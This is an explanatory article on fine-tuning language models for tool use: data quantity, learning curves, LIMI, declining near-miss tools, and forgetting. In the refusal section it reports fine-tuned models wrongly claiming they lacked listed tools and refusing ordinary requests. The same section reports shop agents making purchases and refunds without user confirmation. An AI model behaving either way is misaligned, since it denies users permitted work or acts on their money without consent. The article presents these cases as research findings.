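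OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide suggests far smaller numbers. The platform accepts as few as 10 examples, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI advises adding more if 50 good examples help, and rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more if they change nothing. For an application with 20 functions, 50 examples is only two or three per function. This can be enough because the models on the platform, such as GPT-4.1, are finished assistants that can already read a schema, whereas Gemma 2B had to learn 20 new tokens from scratch. OpenAI is winding the platform down, and has closed it to new users and is letting existing ones create training jobs only for a limited time.

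### Tools the model has never seen

A general assistant can't rely on memorised functions. *Libtt* (2026), which describes software for running AI models on Tenstorrent chips, includes a simple test of how much a broad training set helps. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the 11,300 examples of ToolACE for one and a quarter epochs raised the model's average score on BFCL from 64.8% to 88.5%.

With more lenient grading, the base model scored up to 75.8% before any SFT, so it could already make most of the calls. Up to 11 of the 23.7 points gained after SFT therefore came from giving answers in the expected form. The other 13 or so points are better evidence that the model became more skilled.

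More examples of the same kind may add little. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 examples from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing the right tool, and then on about 5,000. They tested the models on other MetaTool requests and on RoTBench, which has different tools. They also tried renaming the tools without any training. For each tool, the model proposed 32 names from the description, and a program picked the name with the most near-identical alternatives. A tool called "Figlet", for example, became "ascii_converter". The MetaTool column below averages the benchmark's four parts:

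| | MetaTool | RoTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.8 | 58.1 |
| After about 2,500 examples | 72.2 | 61.0 |
| After about 5,000 examples | 72.9 | 59.1 |
| Original model with renamed tools | 76.4 | 68.6 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model worse at generalising to new tools. But RoTBench has only 105 cases, so the drop from 61.0 to 59.1 is a difference of two cases. The clearer result is that better names helped more than either training set. A developer who controls the schemas should try improving them before collecting thousands of examples.

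The largest of these experiments comes from Apple. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had a model write 64 apps containing 10,472 functions that read or change a database. They could then control what made up the training set:

```
tasks = apps × tasks per app × starting databases per task
```

They could also vary how much irrelevant data each database contained. Buying a red mug, for example, is harder if the shop stocks many other products. A teacher model had up to four attempts at each task, and a program kept the first successful one. They trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections of the resulting trajectories and tested them on benchmarks with other tools.

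As the number of tasks grew, adding new apps became more useful than adding tasks for the same apps, and repeating a task with a different database became more useful than writing a new one. Irrelevant data in the databases also became more helpful. Szot and colleagues used the smaller training runs to fit a formula that predicts a model's score from the size and composition of its training set. On the largest runs, which they had left out of the fitting, its average error was 0.029 on a normalised score, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. The number of examples alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle new tools.

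### Examples per tool

Dividing examples by tools gives a rough idea of how differently developers approach the problem:

| Training set | Examples | Tools | Examples per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Octopus v2*, smallest version | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Szot and colleagues | 458,752 | 10,472 | 44 |
| xLAM | 60,000 | 3,673 | 16 |
| Davinci-Tool | 30,395 | 2,260 | 13 |
| SimFC | about 198,000 | 42,600 | 5 |
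| ToolACE | 11,300 | 26,500 | 0.4 |

The figure for xLAM falls to 14 using Laskar and colleagues' higher count of functions. The ratios also don't account for the fact that a single trajectory can call many tools. Davinci-Tool has 13 trajectories per tool but about 84 calls per tool.

At the rate of calls that Laskar and colleagues measured, ToolACE contains about 9,000 calls, so at least two thirds of its tools are never called. Yet training on it raised the BFCL score in *Libtt* by almost 24 points. A model that reads schemas can apparently do well without example calls for most of the tools in its training set. For such a model, the number of different tools probably matters more than the number of examples of each.

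### Longer tasks

Software repair has some of the longest learning curves. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project on training coding agents, reports results for up to 60,000 examples. The share of problems the model solved rose from 6.2% with no examples to 57.8% with all of them. The successful agents also used fewer turns per task, about 94 instead of 115.

The curve was roughly logarithmic, which means that it followed this pattern:

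```
score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(D)
```

D is the number of examples, and b is the number of points gained each time D grows tenfold. Doubling D adds about 0.3·b points, whatever the starting size. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples therefore adds as many points as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but the second doubling requires ten times as many new examples.

It is hard to tell when a curve of score against number of examples has flattened. *SWE-Master* reports signs of saturation beyond 48,000 examples. But going from 48,000 to 60,000 is an increase of only a quarter, which would add about 1.5 points even if every tenfold increase added 15. The curve may look flat at that end while still rising at the same rate per tenfold increase.

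Other coding experiments found similar curves. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), accuracy kept rising up to the largest training set, which had 16,639 trajectories, and reached 22.8% there. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that models with 32 and 72 billion weights, each run in two agent programs, improved roughly logarithmically with training steps. Because that curve uses steps instead of the number of examples, it is weaker evidence about how much data a developer should collect.

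The extra trajectories don't all need new tasks. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) compared coding sets that had one trajectory per task with sets of the same size that had several trajectories for some tasks. Both gave about the same accuracy. When tasks take a lot of work to set up, a developer can therefore have the teacher solve existing ones again. This finding doesn't contradict Apple's results, in which variety became more important as the training sets grew.

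The length of a trajectory can matter as much as the count. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes three training sets of 1,000 trajectories each, grouped by number of turns. On WildClaw, one of the project's benchmarks, the three resulting models behaved quite differently:

| Turns per training trajectory | Tool calls per test task | Productive calls per test task |
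|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 17.7 | 11.7 |
| 21 to 40 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| 41 to 60 | 42.0 | 24.0 |

A model trained on short trajectories apparently learns to stop early. If real tasks take 50 steps, adding more ten-step examples may do little to correct this. However, the difference between the last two groups is small, so lengthening trajectories also seems to have diminishing returns.

### Larger models may need less

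A model that can already make the right calls has less to gain from examples. Emanuilov (2025), in *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, fine-tuned three sizes of BgGPT, a family of Bulgarian assistants, on the same 10,035 conversations. The data contains 16,097 function definitions, so there is fewer than one conversation per function. The resulting models, called TUCAN, took a test of 120 cases:

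| Model size | Before SFT | After SFT | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion weights | 50.00% | 78.75% | 28.75 | 57% |
| 9 billion weights | 78.33% | 86.67% | 8.34 | 38% |
| 27 billion weights | 86.67% | 87.50% | 0.83 | 6% |

The largest model's gain equals one test case. Larger models had less room to improve, but that can't fully explain their smaller gains, because SFT also removed a much smaller share of their errors.

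The smallest model's starting score of 50% is misleading, because half of the test cases require no tool call and the model made none of the calls that the other half required. After SFT, it answered about 40 of the 60 cases that needed a call correctly, but failed five or six of the cases that didn't. Much of its gain came from starting to use tools at all. The 27-billion-weight model already called tools, although it often surrounded its calls with explanations. SFT removed this extra text, which made the output easier for software to read but hardly affected the score.

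*SWE-Dev* reports the opposite pattern for software repair, where additional trajectories helped larger models more. Task difficulty may explain the difference. A large model can be close to its best performance on single calls but still have much to learn about software repair, and it may learn more from the same trajectories than a small model would. A small gain from SFT on an easy benchmark therefore doesn't show that a large model has nothing to gain on long tasks.

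### LIMI and its 78 trajectories

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about small training sets. Inspired by LIMA, it argues that an agent's abilities come from a few carefully chosen demonstrations rather than from large datasets.

The researchers selected 78 tasks in software development and research. Sixty came from professional developers and researchers, and the other 18 from real code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students worked through each task with GPT-5 in a command-line environment called SII CLI, repeating it until they succeeded. They then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a Chinese model with 355 billion weights, on the 78 successful trajectories. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on three existing datasets.

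The main test was AgencyBench. The last column of the table averages seven other scores in programming, customer service and scientific computing, all measured in SII CLI:

| Training data | Examples | AgencyBench | Average of seven other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| AFM web-agent set | 7,610 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| AFM code-agent set | 10,000 | 47.8 | 38.0 |
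| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 |

LIMI leads the model trained on 10,000 examples by 25.7 points. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a 53.7% improvement, which is correct as a relative figure, but at one point they call it 53.7 percentage points.

Even 25.7 points is a large difference, but GLM-4.5 was already an agent. Its developers had trained it for reasoning, coding and tool use, and Xiao and colleagues cite a 90.6% success rate for its tool calls. The result therefore shows that 78 examples can change how a capable agent works, not that they are enough to create one. A base model might have learned far less from them.

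The 78 examples were also very long, averaging 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in all. That is about as long as 600 records from Nvidia's tool-calling data. The training set is still small, but much larger than you would expect from 78 examples.

AgencyBench has only ten tasks. Each has several stages, so a model can get partial credit, but ten tasks are too few to represent agent work in general. One task is to build a browser version of Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The model has to start with a basic board and finish with an advanced computer opponent and replays. To illustrate user queries, Xiao and colleagues describe a Gomoku project with much the same stages. They don't say whether this query came from the training set or the benchmark. If it came from the training set, the model was trained on something very close to a test task.

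The training trajectories and the AgencyBench runs also used the same command-line environment, SII CLI. Xiao and colleagues measured the seven other scores with and without it, which helps show how much it mattered. Without SII CLI, the reported average rose only from 48.7 to 50.0 after training, though the individual scores for LIMI average 49.7. Customer-service scores rose on airline tasks and fell on retail tasks.

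The original model's average on these tests fell from 48.7 without the SII CLI environment to 42.1 with it. LIMI's average on the same seven scores fell less, from 49.7 to 45.6, so part of what the model learned may have been how to work in SII CLI. Xiao and colleagues conclude that access to the environment improved LIMI's average by 7.2 points, but they compare an average that includes AgencyBench with one that leaves it out.

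The comparison with 10,000 examples has another problem, because the two sets differ in tasks, sources and formats as well as size. Two of the three comparison sets lowered the model's AgencyBench score, which suggests that they suited the benchmark badly. A fair test would compare the 78 trajectories with several hundred or several thousand made in the same way. LIMI reports no such run, although its researchers had generated several thousand more queries from GitHub. Its results therefore don't show whether more examples of the same kind would raise the score further.

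In the same experiments, a smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, also improved after training on the same 78 trajectories, rising from 17.0 to 34.3 on AgencyBench. This supports the main result and makes it unlikely that the gain was an accident of a single training run, though the benchmark and environment were the same.

### Other small training sets

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) also used SII CLI, along with a second agent program. It fine-tuned GLM-4.6, the successor to GLM-4.5, on 239 trajectories from chains of connected code changes, and reports a relative gain of 47% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. This supports the idea that a small number of long trajectories can improve an agent, but it isn't a replication of LIMI, since the model, tasks and data all differ.

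GLM-4.6 produced these trajectories itself and also judged which ones to keep, so the gain probably came from making its best behaviour more frequent. This set is also larger than its number of examples suggests. The trajectories average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, for a total of about 20 million tokens and almost 28,000 calls.

Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *C-World*, report a similar result for much smaller models. They built an environment with 5,571 tools from real MCP servers, had agents work on 50 tasks, and took 1,170 training examples from the opening stage, in which the agent looks for suitable tools and calls them. They compared these with ToolACE and with 119,000 examples from Toucan. MCP-Universe, in the table below, is a benchmark that uses real servers:

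| Training data | Examples | Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | Qwen2.5-7B, MCP-Universe | Qwen3-8B, BFCL | Qwen3-8B, MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.9 | 4.4 | 18.3 | 6.4 |
| Toucan | 119,000 | 27.2 | 15.3 | 27.4 | 6.7 |
| ToolACE | 11,300 | 27.1 | 2.2 | 29.5 | 3.3 |
| C-World | 1,170 | 28.6 | 15.3 | 30.1 | 8.9 |

The small set scored highest in every column, but it led Toucan by only 0.02 to 2.7 points. No score was much above 30%, so these models remained poor agents whichever set they were trained on. The scores are far below the BFCL scores in *Libtt*, probably because the two projects tested different parts of the benchmark.

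On BFCL, the three sets had nearly the same effect despite a hundredfold difference in size. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results are within 1.5 points of each other. One plausible explanation is that all three sets taught little beyond the expected format and some basic habits, which take few examples to learn. The results on MCP-Universe depended more on the kind of data. ToolACE, which consists mostly of single exchanges, left both models worse than before, while the C-World examples came from real servers like those in the test.

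So 1,170 examples can work as well as 119,000 if they match the test better. But Xi and colleagues didn't train on 10,000 of their own examples, so their results, like those of LIMI, don't show how much adding more of the same data would have helped.

### Better examples in the same number

Some experiments change the content of the examples but keep the number the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, worked with 6,196 trajectories of agents answering questions about images. Many contained failed searches or other steps that contributed nothing to the answer. For each trajectory, GPT-5.4 recorded which steps supplied information to which later steps, and a program then removed the steps that contributed nothing.

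Training on the original trajectories raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 44.7% to 48.4%, and training on the edited ones raised it to 50.0%. The extra 1.7 points could be partly chance, since the benchmarks have only about 1,100 questions in total. The effect of content is clearer with a cruder edit, in which a model deleted the steps it judged unnecessary. Training on those trajectories lowered accuracy to 44.3%, slightly below the 44.7% before training. The deletions sometimes removed the source of a fact that a later step still used, so the trained model learned to mention information it had never seen.

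Filtering can have a similar effect to adding examples. *Learning to Learn from Context* compares two sets of 3,000 questions about long documents, one limited to questions that the teacher needed the document to answer and the other an unfiltered sample. Training on the filtered set gave a score of 19.2%, compared with 17.8% for the unfiltered set. On the learning curve from the same project, a gain of 1.4 points at that size takes roughly three times as many examples. This comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different teachers.

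### Measuring one's own curve

These results can suggest a starting size, but developers have to measure how many examples their own model and tools need. The most useful method is to train on *nested subsets*, in which each larger training set contains all the examples in the smaller ones. *Learning to Learn from Context* uses this method, with subsets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 9,625 examples.

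The developer should remove near-duplicates, then reserve some tasks for testing before making any training sets. If the model will encounter new tools in use, the test should include tools that don't appear in training. Examples from the same task, or parts of the same conversation, must not be divided between training and testing, because the model may then score well by remembering its training examples.

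It helps to measure the model without fine-tuning first. This requires a good prompt, clear schemas and a parser that accepts the model's usual format. Scoring the answers again more leniently shows how many failures are only in the form of the call. If most are, a few dozen examples or constrained decoding may be enough to fix them.

Shuffling the examples once and taking them in order gives nested training sets, such as the first 50 examples, the first 100, the first 200 and so on. Any difference between the results of two neighbouring sets then comes from the added examples and the randomness of training. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* instead drew each subset separately, so a larger set could lack useful examples that a smaller one happened to contain. With nested sets, however, an unlucky order affects the whole curve of results. Repeating the smaller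 runs with a second shuffle shows how much the order matters, and these runs take little compute.

With the same number of epochs, a model trained on 100 examples gets far fewer updates than one trained on 10,000, so the small set may look worse only because training stopped too soon. Szot and colleagues dealt with this by training until the validation loss began to rise, then using the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Each subset of the data also needs its own complete run, because the early checkpoints of a single long run are saved while the learning rate is still high.

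**Compare each gain with its cost and its uncertainty.** Suppose a developer tests each model on the same 400 requests and gets these invented results:

| Training examples | Correct answers | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | – |
| 100 | 79% | 18 points |
| 200 | 83% | 4 points |
| 400 | 86% | 3 points |
| 800 | 88% | 2 points |
| 1,600 | 89% | 1 point |

The last doubling added 800 examples and gained four correct answers. To see whether this could be chance, the developer can count the requests on which only one of the two models is correct. Suppose the larger training set fixed 20 answers and broke 16. The net gain is 4, and its standard error is about the square root of 20 + 16, which is 6. A gain smaller than its standard error is not a good reason to collect more data, but the extra examples may still have helped. A test with several thousand requests might detect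 a real improvement of one point.

Developers should try a different mixture of examples before a larger one, particularly if adding examples has made little difference from the start. Comparing training sets of equal size but different content can show whether new tools, new tasks for the same tools, or longer trajectories help most. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), increasing the training set from 900 to 6,000 examples did not reduce the number of tool calls. More data of the same kind can't correct a habit that the examples don't address, so the developer should read a sample of the remaining errors and write examples for those.

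## Teaching a model when not to call a tool

Models often call tools they don't need. On the BFCL tests that offer only irrelevant functions, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 80.2% for leading models, so they called a useless function about one time in five. Open models did so in up to 37.5% of cases. As in the weather example, a model should also hold back when a detail is missing or it can answer by itself. (Refusing harmful requests is a separate matter.)

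### Why examples of calls teach constant calling

During SFT, the decision to call is one more token to predict. Suppose a share q of the training examples open with a call, and the model can't yet tell which requests need one. It then gives the marker that opens a call the same probability p every time, and its average loss on that token is:

```
loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)
```

A model that ignores the input minimizes its loss by calling a tool as often as the training examples do. If every example opens with a call, the model does best by always calling. If 90% do, the lowest loss it can reach this way is 0.33 nats, and it can only improve on that by finding something in the input that separates requests that need a call from those that don't. At 99% the figure is 0.06, which leaves little to gain from learning the difference. The model may also learn to rely on a feature that separates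 the two kinds of request only in the training data.

Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, used 17,801 records to fine-tune a Spanish-language security model of about 660 million parameters. Correct calls rose from 42.8% to 54.8% on 166 new prompts that needed a tool, but the fine-tuned model also called a tool on 70 of 72 prompts that needed none. The model handled 17 of 48 general security questions without a tool call before SFT and none afterwards.

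Only 2,801 of the records came from the tool-use set, in which almost every model turn is a tool call. The other 15,000 contained reasoning about security. If the security records listed no tools, the model could lower its loss by learning to call a tool whenever any were listed, and the ordinary answers in those records would not teach it when to leave listed tools unused. Adding about 4,400 records from a much larger teacher model barely helped, as the model still called a tool on 68 of the 72 prompts.

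Santillana trained each version only once, and how often a model correctly avoids calling a tool can vary a lot between runs. Santillana also trained a larger model from the same series twice, with the same data in a different order. At 40% of the way through training, one copy correctly made no call on 39% of the no-call prompts and the other on 57%. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall to almost zero, but it could explain smaller differences between single runs.

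### How refusals spread

Too many refusals in the training data cause the opposite problem. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small assistant that could already call tools. Of their 20,977 training examples, they made 5,976 in a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, email, a calendar and a task list. The other 15,001 came from three public sets: ToolACE, Nvidia's Nemotron data and Hermes, another function-calling set.

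After fine-tuning, success on new office tasks of the same kinds rose from 52.6% to 99.4%, but accuracy on BFCL's non-live tests fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The original model called a tool for all 400 simple Python requests, while the fine-tuned model answered 374 of them without a call. In 255 of those answers, it wrote that it had no access to a tool listed in its input.

Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to the public data. About 780 of the Nemotron trajectories contained stock phrases about lacking a tool or being limited to the tools listed. About 16% of all the examples opened without a tool call, and the office data included an arithmetic question answered in prose. The model apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like a request to compute something. The problem didn't show up in the office tests because every task in them either needed a call or was plainly unrelated to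 the tools.

To fix this, they removed 1,751 public trajectories that contained refusal templates, capped examples that open without a call at 5% of each public source, and dropped the arithmetic question. This restored non-live accuracy to 84.8%. The cleaned set had 20,975 examples, two fewer than before, so size doesn't explain the recovery. The table also includes two later versions of the cleaned set. The table's last column counts purchases, cancellations and refunds that the model made without the user's confirmation, across 547 tasks in a simulated shop whose tools never appeared in training.

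| Training data | Office tasks | BFCL non-live | BFCL irrelevance | Unconfirmed shop actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 7 |
| Original set | 99.4 | 31.4 | 95.8 | 37 |
| Cleaned set | 99.2 | 84.8 | 75.0 | 24 |
| Cleaned set with missing-tool declines | 99.6 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 42 |
| Cleaned set with near-miss declines | 99.0 | 86.7 | 89.6 | 64 |

The 95.8% for irrelevance doesn't show that the model can tell when a tool is needed, because a model that almost never calls one will pass nearly all of those tests. Phi-4-mini, another model in the same experiments, scored 100% on them before any fine-tuning and 0% on every test that needed a call, because BFCL's parser couldn't find a call in any of its answers. Irrelevance scores therefore mean little without scores on tests that need a call.

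Cleaning also lowered the irrelevance score to 75.0%, well below the original model's 88.8%. Every public trajectory left in the set contained a call. In the failures that Kovalenko and Redchych read, the model called whichever function was closest in topic. Asked for an external rate of return, for example, it called a tool that computes the internal one. The same cleaned data lowered the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's score from 81.2% to 35.4%.

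### Declining when a tool almost fits

They first tried to teach the model to hold back from unnecessary tool calls again by removing the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks, so that the only correct response was to say what was missing. This left the non-live irrelevance score at 75.0% and lowered the live score from 74.4% to 66.4%. The model had learned to decline when no suitable tool was listed, but the BFCL tests always list a tool that looks plausible.

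In a *near-miss* decline, the model has a tool that looks relevant but cannot fulfil the request. If the weather function returned only current conditions, a request for next week's forecast would be a near miss. To make these examples, Kovalenko and Redchych took public requests that had been answered with a tool call and replaced the tools with one to three others on a similar topic. The original model declined 3,831 of the 6,000 resulting requests, and they added 1,500 of those to the training set, using the model's own replies as the answers. The irrelevance score rose to 89.6%, and the model's average across the BFCL tests was 70.0%, compared with 68.7% before any fine-tuning.

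Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that a model learns to decline in response to the particular cue in its training examples. The results fit this, but the two sets of declines also differed in other ways. The near-miss set was more than twice as large, came from public requests, and used replies the original model had written. Part of its effect may have been to keep the rest of the data from training out the model's existing tendency to decline. The original model declined 213 of the 240 non-live irrelevance prompts and the fine-tuned model declined 215, so the examples mainly restored an ability the original model already had.

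In the shop, near-miss training raised the number of unconfirmed actions from 24 to 64. Success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5% because the model stopped asking before it acted. The examples contrasted a tool that fits with one that doesn't, and Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that this made the model better at deciding when to call a tool but less likely to ask for confirmation first.

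The training examples in which the model declines because a tool is missing also had side effects. They made the 4B model much better at noticing when an email's supposed sender had never written, but they made smaller models call tools less often. Falcon3-3B went from an average of 6.2 tool calls per shop task to 0.01, and its success rate halved.

### Training on wrong turns

Another approach is to show the model what it should not do. Kovalenko and Redchych built 7,580 pairs, each a good and a bad next turn for the same conversation. The bad turns included wrong arguments, repeated reads, unconfirmed deletions and needless refusals. They started from the model trained on the cleaned set and compared three ways of training on the pairs against a control that got the same number of further SFT steps. *Unlikelihood training* directly lowers the probability of the bad turn, *negative preference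 optimisation* (NPO) also lowers it but limits how far it can fall, and DPO contrasts the good turn with the bad one.

| Further training | Harder office tasks | Shop tasks | BFCL irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 81.3 | 83.7 | 77.5 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| NPO | 77.4 | 71.3 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 78.7 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Unlikelihood, refusal pairs only | 78.7 | 87.8 | 36.2 |

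No method trained on all the pairs beat plain SFT on the office or shop tasks. Some penalties also suppressed correct behaviour. One type of pair penalised completing several tasks one at a time when a single call could do them all, and after unlikelihood training, success at putting several items in a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. DPO made the model more careful, with 5 unconfirmed shop actions against 24 for the control, but the model completed fewer tasks. The losses from unlikelihood training appeared again in a second run, while the results for NPO varied between runs.

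The last row shows that the refusal pairs mainly changed how readily the model called tools. That helped in the shop, where almost every task needs a call, but sharply lowered the irrelevance score. In every pair the call was preferred to the refusal, so none of them taught the model that declining can be better than calling a tool that nearly fits.

### Asking, declining and calling in When2Call

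Pairs that reward both calling and not calling a tool can work much better. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built a benchmark of 3,652 questions with four possible responses: call a tool, ask for missing information, say that the available tools can't help, or answer directly. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. To make the difficult cases, they had a model write related questions that the tool couldn't answer, or remove a required detail from a question that the tool could answer.

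Ross and colleagues trained two base models in three ways. The first used SFT on existing tool-use data. The second added examples made the same way as the benchmark, with about two calls for every question or refusal. The third followed SFT on the existing data with a form of preference tuning.

| Model and training | When2Call | BFCL calls | BFCL irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, existing data | 47.8 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
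| 4B, When2Call SFT | 67.8 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| 4B, preference tuning | 69.1 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8B, existing data | 49.1 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| 8B, When2Call SFT | 68.2 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| 8B, preference tuning | 70.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

After SFT, the 4B model scored 26 points higher on irrelevance, which tests whether a model avoids calling a tool when none fits, but 6 points lower on requests that needed a call. With preference tuning, it gained 36 points on irrelevance and lost about 4 on requests that needed a call, while the 8B model lost nothing on those requests.

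Half of the preference pairs contrast the right kind of response with a wrong kind. The other half contrast a correct call with a damaged version that has a missing argument, a wrong value or a call left out, to preserve the model's ability to call tools. This balance may explain why preference tuning succeeded here when Kovalenko and Redchych's pairs did not. But the preference set was also larger than the SFT set, and the models were different, so the comparison doesn't show that preference tuning is inherently better at teaching a model when not to call a tool.

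Ross and colleagues tried a simpler method, pairing random tools with unrelated questions. The 4B model learned to refrain from calling tools, but it then called them too rarely when they were needed.

### When the tool works but the model doesn't need it

A model doesn't need a calculator to answer "What is 12 + 7?", even though the tool fits the question. Whether it needs a tool depends on its own ability, which isn't described in the tool's schema. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests this decision with tasks that range from small sums to trillion-scale arithmetic, and from well-known facts to invented ones.

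To make SFT examples, its researchers first had the model attempt each training task without tools. If it succeeded, its direct answer became the target. If it failed, the target was a trajectory in which it used the tool. The examples therefore reflected the student's own gaps instead of a teacher's. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,250 test tasks:

| Method | Accuracy | Calls per task |
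|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89.2 | 0.941 |
| SFT on 900 examples | 91.3 | 0.951 |
| SFT on 6,000 examples | 90.0 | 0.998 |
| LoRA on 6,000 examples | 89.6 | 0.937 |
| Probe trained on 900 examples | 88.5 | 0.582 |

The *probe* is a small classifier whose input is the model's internal activations after it has read the request but before it writes anything. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, it would rank the pair correctly about 95% of the time. Based on the probe's prediction, a program starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 0.7 points.

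So the model already had the information needed for a better decision, but SFT didn't make it use that information. One plausible reason is that the SFT loss covers the entire response, of which the decision is only the first few tokens, whereas the probe is trained on the decision alone.

The result has limits. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, SFT with 900 examples did cut calls by 18%, and the researchers don't rule out that other fine-tuning recipes would work. The probe also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by almost 10 points. It may rely partly on how difficult a task looks. At one setting, a second probe that learned only to separate easy tasks from hard ones came within 3 points of the first, with about as many calls.

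A model can also call tools less often without getting better at deciding when to call them. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) changed how often models called tools by adjusting one direction in their activations. Gemma-4-E4B normally searched 26 percentage points more often for obscure facts than for well-known ones. Removing that direction reduced the gap to 2 points, so the model had lost most of its ability to tell when a search was worthwhile.

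### Composition against quantity

A model trained on a very large number of examples can still call tools when it shouldn't. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a model with 500 million weights that trained on about 816,000 function-calling examples, roughly 46 times as many records as in Santillana's experiment. It scored 15.3% on BFCL irrelevance. When multi-turn trajectories made up 21% of the mix, the score rose to 90.7%. The developers think the prose summaries in these trajectories taught the model that its turns are usually text. If so, the model mostly learned to call tools less often, as we would expect from the formula for p. This would fit the tradeoff they found, at this size, between calling tools reliably and refraining from calls.

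Developers have reached different answers on the best share of no-call examples. *Hammer* (2024), which describes small function-calling models trained on xLAM data, found the best overall balance with about 10% irrelevance examples, or 7,500. Ross and colleagues preferred about a third. Kovalenko and Redchych matched the original model's restraint with near-miss declines that made up 7% of their set. *Hammer* says the best share depends on the model and the data. It probably also depends on how closely the declines resemble the cases the model will meet.

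Quantity still matters within each kind of example. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), about a much smaller model from the same series as Santillana's, reports that 296 tool-use examples at a ratio of 1 to 211 produced no tool use, while a ratio of 1 to 21 produced plenty. The second ratio probably also meant more tool-use examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their share from the effect of their number. But it shows that a model can fail to learn a decision that is in its training data if examples of it are too rare.

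A developer therefore needs enough examples of each decision, with inputs similar enough that the model can't choose by topic or by the mere presence of a tool. For the weather function, such a group might look like this:

| Request, with the same tool on offer | Right response |
|---|---|
| "What's the weather in Paris now?" | Call the function |
| "What's the weather now?" | Ask which place |
| "What will the weather be in Paris next week?" | Say that the tool covers only current conditions |
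| "Why does it rain?" | Answer directly |

A tool that deletes files or spends money needs another row, in which the model has everything it needs to make the call but asks for confirmation first.

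## Unintended effects: lost skills, weaker refusals and changed character

Training on Kovalenko and Redchych's near-miss declines taught a model to recognize when a tool didn't fit a request, but the model also stopped asking users to confirm refunds. None of those examples involved a confirmation. The SFT loss covers only the recorded outputs, so it does nothing to preserve an ability or habit that the examples leave out.

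### Why learning one task damages another

Pretraining ends near a minimum of the loss on its own text. Any large move away from that point makes the model worse at predicting this text, and Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, estimate by how much. If SFT changes the weights by Δ, the old loss rises by about:

```
rise ≈ ½ · Δᵀ H Δ
```

H describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. Suppose two weights don't interact, and the first has a curvature of 100 and the second a curvature of 1. Moving the first by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005. The new examples contain no information about this difference, so SFT may well move both weights equally far. Doubling both moves would quadruple the increase in the old loss, which is one reason developers use low learning rates for SFT.

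For a single matrix W, which turns an input x into an output Wx, the approximation that Liu and colleagues use for H gives:

```
rise ≈ ½ · average of (δᵀ ΔW x)²
```

Here x is the matrix's input on pretraining text, so ΔW x is the change SFT makes to the matrix's output on that text. The vector δ measures how much the old loss depends on each part of the output. An update does little harm if it barely changes this output, or changes only parts that the old loss hardly depends on. The errors that follow training on unfamiliar facts are consistent with this, since Kaplan and colleagues found the most damage where new names resembled old ones.

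### How much full fine-tuning and LoRA forget

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on about 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, and separately on 103 million tokens of maths questions with answers. In other runs they continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of plain code or mathematical web pages. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science:

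| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers | 41.4% | 50.9% | 64 |
| Plain code | 54.5% | 61.7% | 256 |
| Maths questions and answers | 55.9% | 56.7% | 256 |
| Mathematical web pages | 61.3% | 61.6% | 256 |

Guessing would score about 33% on these tests, so the model kept little of the ability they measure after full fine-tuning on programming questions. The mathematical web pages did the least damage. They consist largely of English sentences, as the earlier training text did, so training on them still penalises the loss of some of the same skills.

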